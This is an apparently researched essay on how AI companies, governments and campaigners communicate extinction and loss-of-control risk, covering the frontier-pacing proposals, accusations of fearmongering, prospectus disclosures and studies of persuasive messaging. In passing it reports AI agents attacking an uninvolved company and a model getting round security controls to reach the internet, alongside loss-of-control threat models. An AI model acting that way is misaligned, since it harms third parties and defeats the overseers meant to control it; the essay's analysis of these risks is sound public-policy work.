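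A legislator deciding whether to allow superintelligence should ask for the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it. The overall figure includes a guess about whether governments will step in, which depends partly on what the legislator herself does. Coxon's estimate is also conditional, because it applies "on the current path". If governments impose a slowdown and nothing terrible happens, his estimate may still have been right.

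Coxon and Dwyer, too, may agree more than it seemed. He told the Council that humanity would probably lose control, while she said the percentage didn't matter and spoke of her company's commitment. But Dwyer thinks no company should train a model without an extremely strong case that it can control the result, and Coxon thinks nobody knows how to control any AI system yet. Anyone who accepts both statements should conclude that the training has to stop. If Coxon and Dwyer do disagree, it is about whether companies can make that case today, which outside experts could examine.

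### The AI Security Institute's letter

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has warned about the risk without putting a number on it. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read out parts of a letter from the institute when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter, which said that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that nobody can be sure how far this will go. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

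This is far more informative than Altman's remark in 2023 that things could "go quite wrong". MPs could tell that the institute was worried about loss of control, that this worry depended on the current course continuing, and that its experts might be mistaken. They could also look at some of the evidence. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months and, by February, in under five months.

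The passages Burnham read gave no date, however, and described the result only as "potentially significant consequences for harm", which might mean a wave of hacking or the end of humanity. "Could" can also refer to a wide range of probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The institute's staff may differ as much over what "could" means, and the MPs who heard it almost certainly did.

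The institute could have given a range without claiming more knowledge than it had. A range such as "somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent by 2035" (an invented example) would have shown MPs that the experts were very uncertain but didn't consider the danger negligible. People would probably have quoted the 50 and dropped the 5, but verbal caveats are easy to lose as well. ITPro's paraphrase of the institute's main sentence, for example, leaves out "highly uncertain".

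Burnham could make his proposals without a number for the risk. He wanted other countries to agree that AI should do what people want, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts should check their work, and that the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Dwyer's argument holds for most of these precautions. They would still require a change at home. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had told the Commons committee in October that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute considered dangerous.

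## When company heads warn: sincerity, self-interest and the charge of fearmongering

On 30 November 2026, the day Andy Burnham read out the AI Security Institute's letter, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay calling for limits on advanced AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted public bodies to be able to block a dangerous model, a power that the institute's director had told MPs he lacked. Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier and raised 81.3 billion dollars, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Having just sold so many shares, the company had an interest in how people pictured its technology. For over a year, critics had been accusing it of frightening people for profit.

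### What the company heads said

Amodei had begun the autumn's exchange on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). He writes that two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying their alignment then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

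The essay opens by listing the risks of losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but does not list extinction. Amodei's most specific fear is that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI improves. He wanted governments to require every leading AI company to host outside evaluators, help companies in democracies agree on standards and speed, and seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators at once. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same that day.

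Both men used plainer language at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Altman's sentence was clear even to people without technical training, unlike his vague answer to the Senate in 2023. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models and promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary". Altman promised a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism", but this does not commit OpenAI to anything that anyone could check.

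Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block the dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Regulators could stop the training or release of any model above a set level of capability if its safeguards hadn't kept up. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period.

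Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role.

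| Date and speaker | Danger described | Asked of governments | Company's own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September, Amodei | agents that take over the internet, with worse to follow | require evaluators, help companies coordinate, negotiate abroad | evaluators with access like an employee's |
| 23 September, Amodei | "a risk to humanity as a whole" | common global testing standards | slow down "as much as necessary" |
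| 23 September, Altman | people lose "control of the future" | democratic decisions and international cooperation | a "middle path" |
| 30 November, Amodei | loss of control, biological weapons | a law with power to block models | six-week delay, 14-day wait |
| 30 November, Altman and Brockman | AI "beyond our control" | nothing specific | publish its perplexity figures |

None of these descriptions uses the word extinction, but not all of them are evasive. Permanently losing control of the future is also an existential risk, and Altman named it twice. Amodei had explained his own caution about language in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. He has also been cautious about what he asks for. In *Policy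 on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says his earlier, more modest policy requests weren't enough but had felt like all that was possible. Leahy and Alfour attacked this practice in 2023, although Amodei has now admitted to it publicly.

### How the warnings changed in the retelling

Amodei had delayed one stage of training for one model. The headline of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic "halts" its next model, though the article itself describes the delay correctly. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report, first says that the company had delayed the model's release and mentions pretraining only later. Delaying pretraining is easy to confuse with delaying release, because Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Smaller research projects continued, as UA.News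 notes. Someone who read only the Freedom Bunker headline would think Anthropic had given up much more than it had, and might feel deceived on learning the details.

Reports of the Hugging Face attack erred in the opposite direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* places the rogue agents in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* calls the episode an experiment by the two companies. Hugging Face was the victim and had not agreed to any experiment. Amodei's label, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", may have caused the mistake. The mistake makes the event sound much less worrying, because a failed joint test is an embarrassment, whereas AI agents breaking into an uninvolved company is close to what people fear from loss of control.

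After the UN meeting, the Associated Press's *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the company heads had "pleaded" with the UN to save the world. Yeni Şafak wrote that Amodei had outlined "two existential threats", one of them bioterrorism. In his quoted remarks, Amodei doesn't call bioterrorism existential, and an attack could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

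President Trump has made the terminology even more confusing by deciding that the US government will call AI "super intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The official US term now covers ordinary chatbots, so a legislator who follows that usage could mistake OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence for a limit on products people already have.

### The case that fear is good business

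In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules or regulators that serve its own interests. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation and disagrees with it. Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because a company that makes AI could profit from warnings about it in several ways.

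Warnings can work as advertising. When a company warns that its models may soon be able to seize the internet, it also tells customers that those models are extremely capable. For a similar reason, Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement".

Regulation can also protect companies that are already large. If a law costs every developer 50 million dollars a year in audits and lawyers, a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars loses 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of 100 million loses half. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this complaint about Amodei's November essay. He said that the leading companies would write the rules and "close the club behind them", and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the off switch. Critics can also point to Amodei's September essay, where he writes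 that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading companies keep their advantage over the rest.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised the question of money in a letter to Amodei on 5 October 2026, before Anthropic's share offering. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own figure of 25 per cent, and accused Amodei of an instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion. He wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead.

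Trump has been more dismissive. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and later told the UN in September that he would not "stifle growth", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. He added, however, that the technology would need watching closely.

These accusations partly conflict. Sacks thought the warnings were a clever commercial strategy, whereas they puzzled Moreno because they seemed likely to put investors off. Trump's word implies that the people giving the warnings know they are false. Those people include Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom has an AI company to promote.

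### What the evidence supports

The fear is older than the companies, as David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Canada's parliament. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published his essay on machines wiping people out. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. So neither man invented the worry to sell a product. But a sincere belief can become convenient later, and its age doesn't show whether a company exaggerates it now.

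Most large technology companies also play the danger down. If talk of catastrophe sold AI, Meta, Google and Nvidia would probably use it. Instead, Huang insists that no slowdown will happen, and in October the company representatives in New York preferred to talk about safeguards. This is decent evidence against the advertising theory as an account of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence against the charge that one company warns of danger to stand out as the careful one, because that reputation is worth more when the others seem careless. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. By his own account, his reputation for caution helps him hire, though that is different from a reputation for making dangerous products.

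The specific rules Amodei requests are the best evidence on whether he is seeking regulatory capture. A company trying to capture regulation would typically want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. A waiting period of up to 90 days would also hurt Anthropic more than most companies, since Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code in the company's systems. Le Pogam's complaint has less force against these rules because Amodei describes them as aimed only at the leading developers. A small company making video tools would escape them unless it tried to train a model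 at that level.

OpenAI's plan is more vulnerable to the charge. OpenAI proposed the measure, and outsiders cannot verify its figures because they come from its internal code. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some kinds of improvement. The plan also depends on rivals agreeing to restrain what they build, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. That is why Amodei's September essay suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. A legislator could reasonably support an exemption and insist that officials attend the meetings.

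Albergotti, who has covered companies for many years, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That seems the better reading of the evidence. But company heads can exaggerate sincerely, or cynically use a true warning to sell shares. A legislator who investigates Amodei's motives can learn how far to trust his unsupported word, though she still has to look at the evidence about AI to judge whether his warnings are true.

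### Why they don't simply stop

Other critics think the company heads are sincere, and that this makes their conduct worse. They ask why someone who believes his industry may bring disaster on humanity still works in it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, granted in a debate that Anthropic's staff really are worried. But he called the company one of the biggest offenders at "tractability washing", meaning that a careful company working on AI makes the problem look solvable and makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

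Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". More broadly, he argues that Anthropic lowers the total risk by showing other companies that careful practices can succeed.

That argument works only if Anthropic's existence lowers the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can judge with confidence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic. If the company's example makes its competitors more careful and the chance falls to 18 per cent, Amodei is right to continue, even though 18 per cent is still frightening. If its competition speeds everyone up and the chance rises to 22 per cent, he should close the company. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so he is betting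 that the good effect is larger than the bad one. He also earns a great deal of money by continuing, which gives other people good reason to check his reasoning.

A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't oblige one company to stop alone, but it does make it hard to justify opposing a stop that includes everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant countries and companies took part. Amodei's position, that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", doesn't separate feasibility from desirability. A legislator needs separate answers, because if the only objection is that a pause is infeasible, she could work on making it feasible. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning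 superintelligence. A plan may still be possible, but not having one makes it more urgent to know the conditions for stopping.

Bengio told the Security Council not to accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", because the companies' own choices had created the race. He is right about how it began, but once several companies are racing, one of them can leave without ending the race. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and would presumably have released them whatever Anthropic did.

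### Acts that would tell a sincere company from an insincere one

Anyone can write an essay, whether or not they believe what it says. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that reveals what someone believes because a person who believed otherwise would not find it worthwhile. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers could learn something about applicants from their degrees even if the applicants had learned nothing useful while earning them.

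Suppose looking responsible is worth 3 billion dollars to an AI company, in customers, recruits and goodwill. An insincere company will accept any precaution that costs less than that. A sincere company gets the same 3 billion and also values the added safety, say at 5 billion, so it will pay up to 8. If b is the benefit of looking responsible, s the value a sincere company puts on safety and c the cost of the act, the act separates the two companies only when

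b < c < b + s.

A precaution costing 1 billion is no evidence of sincerity, because the sincere and the insincere company both take it. One costing 5 billion is strong evidence, because only the sincere company takes it. One costing 10 billion is too expensive for either, so refusing it doesn't show that a company is insincere. Closing down is probably too expensive in this sense for Anthropic and OpenAI. The precaution must also be visible to outsiders, since an insincere company could otherwise falsely claim to have taken it.

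Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because safety research is exempt and the company judges what qualifies. Both measures may be expensive, but outsiders can't see enough to learn much from them.

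Anthropic sent a stronger signal earlier in 2026 by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. A finished model earns nothing while it is held back, and customers can see that they can't buy it. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But the pause followed an incident in which a model got round security controls and reached the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts. An insincere company might also pause after such an incident, to avoid lawsuits or anger from senators.

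Embedded evaluators could be the most informative measure, provided they have real access and may publish what they find, because a company with something to hide has the most to lose from them. Mowshowitz praises both companies for the commitment but reports that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic could make its next delay easier to believe by publishing the tests a model must pass before training resumes and letting the evaluators announce the results.

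Legislators negotiate with the companies' lobbyists, so they can see for themselves whether Anthropic's staff still oppose federal limits on state laws when a committee offers them a comfortable compromise. That is one sign of whether the company's warnings are sincere.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells new shares to the public must publish a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the prospectus misstates a material fact, or omits one that the law requires or that is needed to keep the document from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. This is much stricter than the law on Senate testimony, which lets a witness keep quiet about his worst fear.

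Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Stan adds that the prospectus mentioned the risk of action by the US government. These passages present caution as a threat to profits, and an investor can't learn from them how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is.

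Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk, and that Amodei's essay called it "safety leadership" a month later. This is tailoring, but both descriptions are true, and investors could read about the delay before buying shares. The filing also makes Amodei's claim more credible. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

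A prospectus is less useful for finding out what company heads fear, because lawyers list every danger they can think of. A sentence about catastrophe might reflect their caution rather than Amodei's beliefs. Statements of opinion also carry some legal risk. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a sincere opinion merely because it proves wrong, but may be able to if the company left out facts that undercut the basis for it. If Anthropic's directors told investors they believed its future models would be safe but left out internal evidence to the contrary, the investors might be able to sue.

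Moreno asked about inviting people to invest in a product that might kill them. An investor who cares only about returns can ignore extinction and consider only the futures in which she survives, because if AI kills everyone, money in a savings account is as worthless as money in Anthropic shares. In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and one who cares only about returns would consider a lawsuit or a lost customer more important than extinction.

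## Fitting the message to the audience: guides and experiments

Anthropic described the same delay as a threat to revenue when addressing investors and as safety leadership when addressing Amodei's readers. Campaigners who warn of extinction also tailor their message to their listeners, and some have published advice on how to do it. Most of this advice comes from experience in meetings and conversations, but researchers have begun to test in experiments whether particular messages change people's minds.

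### What the guides advise

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is a short guide to raising the subject. It suggests beginning with values that listeners already hold, such as wanting cars that don't blow up. It also advises speakers to listen first, because a worry about unemployment may really be a worry about losing control over one's life, which leads naturally to the larger danger. It encourages them to point to real incidents, admit what they don't know and leave people with some hope. It recommends replacing the jargon "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control".

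Alon Torres used material from ControlAI and PauseAI to make the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a one-page card for people who visit congressional offices. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres (2026) describes it as a personal reference that visitors shouldn't hand out. The card divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes of thanks, five on who is worried, seven on how AI works, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and requests. The requests include a ban on superintelligence and an international treaty. Torres advises visitors not to "lead with doom" but to show the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement early. So a visitor who follows the card will probably mention extinction within the first few minutes anyway.

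Torres also tells visitors not to change their message for each audience, which seems to contradict the Center for AI Safety's advice to start from the listener's own worries. The two are compatible if "message" means what the speaker claims rather than where she starts. A change of wording keeps the claim the same, a change of emphasis alters the order of true points or the time each one gets, and a change of content alters the claims themselves.

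| Advice | Kind of change | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "existential risk" with "human extinction" | mostly wording | understands at once, but doesn't hear about futures in which people survive without power |
| Replace it with "worst-case outcomes" | content | can't tell extinction from a very bad cyberattack |
| Begin with the signatories, or with deepfakes | emphasis | loses nothing if the speaker gets to extinction in time |
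| Say that experts' estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent | content | doesn't learn that many experts give much lower figures |

The last piece of advice comes from the card's list of replies to common objections. If a legislator says that experts disagree, the visitor should answer that they disagree about the size and timing of the risk, but that "Even the floor is 10%". This is false, since a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 1 per cent or less. The card also claims, without a source, that developers understand about 3 per cent of their systems, and it credits its tips to "140+ congressional briefings", although García Martínez held those meetings with British parliamentarians. A congressional aide who checked any of these claims would have reason to doubt the others.

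Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that messages to both conservatives and liberals start with present problems, such as jobs and data centres, then move to the attack on Hugging Face, future catastrophes and finally specific rules. Torres's card suits officials who think about national security. It proposes banning superintelligence through the defence, homeland security and intelligence authorities, and mentions that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed the call for a ban. Religious groups have received less attention, and there seem to be no published experiments on how they or security officials respond to warnings about extinction.

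### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Two of the experiments used only Americans, and in the third, half the participants were British. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

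Compared with the control group, people who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is a modest effect, about 7 per cent of the scale's range.

Reading about existential risks did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Even after reading about existential risks, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

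A witness therefore has little reason to fear that mentioning extinction will make listeners stop caring about deepfakes. But participants in these experiments can rate both dangers highly, whereas a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

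### Extinction against jobs and children

A message can also raise concern without moving anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings would make Americans more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

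Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, but appealed more to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for non-profits concerned with the effects of technology, conclude that campaigners should begin with everyday harms. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests, outside audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that legislators might pass only something like age limits, which would do nothing about a system that nobody can control.

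The ranking shows which messages people preferred, but not how well any of them worked. One theme has to come last whether all six would make people sign a petition or none would, and without a control group the researchers can't tell these cases apart. With only three messages per theme, a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and one badly written message could have done the same to existential risk. The test also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when loss of control was harder to picture.

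To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They admit that they inferred this from research on other topics and did not test whether it applies to warnings about AI. That research, on terror management theory, is also less secure than they imply. Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments, did not find the effect.

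Studies of fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, are more encouraging. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Compared with other messages or no message, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

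Most of these studies were about health, which limits how far their results apply to AI. A smoker who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking, but a voter who is afraid of superintelligence can do little except write to her representative. The finding may apply better to representatives, who can co-sponsor a bill, if the speaker asks for something specific. Both guides recommend offering listeners something to do. Smokers also already know that cancer is real, while many people who hear about extinction from AI doubt that it could happen, and frightening them more won't remove that doubt.

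### Making the danger plausible

In late July 2026 the firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. One script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In a second round in August, Engagious replaced the company heads with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering. Participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had prompted this by conceding that the danger sounded like science fiction.

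That concession is one of several reasons for caution about the result. Engagious also changed the arguments about present harms between rounds, and it doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effect was. Describing a real attack probably helps, because it replaces a prediction with an event, but these tests can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

In the first round, participants supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners who want only these measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. However, the six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is much harder to justify to people who don't share the fear behind it.

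The tests also cast doubt on Torres's advice to begin with who is concerned, at least when the people named are company heads and the listener is an American conservative. Scientists may not be an easy replacement. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a study in which Americans rated AI scientists' trustworthiness at 2.97, against about 3.6 for scientists in general.

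The speaker may matter less than campaigners think. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But the message was about AI's effect on the environment, and neither messenger was selling AI or had given up a job to speak. A more useful experiment would attribute the same warning to Amodei, Hinton, a retired general and a pastor, and compare how conservatives react to each.

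Plausibility also depends on what listeners think AI is. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which researchers gave 250 people one of five definitions of AI. The two that worked best presented AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and they made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious. Such a definition helps a campaigner explain how old data can produce biased decisions. But people who hear it may struggle to see how AI could break into another company, so a campaigner who fears loss of control would do better to explain what AI agents can now do.

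### One good message or several

Experiments on political advertising offer the best evidence on whether to write a separate message for each kind of listener. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how different people responded to a set of advertisements. They then used a computer model to choose the advertisement most likely to persuade each new participant, and compared this with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.

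When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, choosing them to suit each person was about 70 per cent more persuasive on average. The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies tested and was smaller in a second experiment. Using several facts about a person, such as age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than using one. David Rand, one of the researchers, therefore told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he meant targeting based on many personal details.

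A later experiment found no advantage in tailoring. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages to suit each reader's personal characteristics. The tailored messages raised support for a position by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be chance. Having a good argument seemed to matter more than fitting it to the reader.

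These results suggest that campaigners on AI should write one strong message and perhaps a second version for an audience known to react differently, as conservatives did to the warnings from company heads. A dozen versions would take more work for little or no gain. However, the studies dealt with ordinary political issues, and people may have less settled views about extinction from AI, which could make tailoring more or less effective.

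It is also hard to predict which message will persuade best. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments by American campaigns, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They found that advertisements differed somewhat in persuasiveness, but that common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in predicting which would do best. A rule such as "start with present harms" may work for one script but not the next, so a campaign that can afford it should test its own script instead of relying on a guide.

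The best recent result in favour of personalising comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method. It tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, concerned science funding, and those who used the system on that subject wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The other experiment, with 894 participants, concerned an attack on satellites. In each, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

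| What the researchers measured | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer but clearly changed policy views only on satellites. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. That is encouraging for anyone explaining AI risk, which is also technical and unfamiliar to most legislators.

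The experiments don't show that personalising caused the difference, though. People who used the system wrote for about six minutes, whereas the first comparison group only read. In the study of science funding, that group also read a different story, about a girl whose cancer had been cured. To isolate the effect of personalising, Ashkinaze and colleagues would need a group that co-wrote a story about a stranger in the same situation. Vividly imagining her own family's last day also gives a legislator no evidence about how likely it is to happen.

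### Admitting uncertainty

Some speakers leave out caveats because they fear that admitting doubt will make audiences trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

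This supports giving legislators a range, which the AI Security Institute did not do in the passages that Burnham read out. The result may not fully apply to extinction risk. A range around an immigration figure is usually narrow and reflects imperfect counting of something that has already happened. A range for the chance of extinction may be very wide, and listeners may conclude that the witness is only guessing.

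*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey of about 570 people, most of them in one main poll. Researchers asked each person how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed them one of eleven texts, including a control, and asked again. In the first version of the survey, many more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A reader who commented at AI Impacts attributed this to the counterarguments and suggested following each one with a reply.

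So a speaker who presents both sides may keep her listeners' trust but persuade fewer of them. If the counterarguments are good, some listeners are right to lower their estimates of the risk.

### From survey panels to legislators

In almost all of these experiments, members of the public were paid to read something on a screen. A legislator has advisers, a party and lobbyists to consider, and she can question the speaker. An event at Harvard in March 2026 was more like a briefing. The audience heard Soares speak for about 13 minutes, listened to a longer discussion in which a physicist put objections to him, and then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

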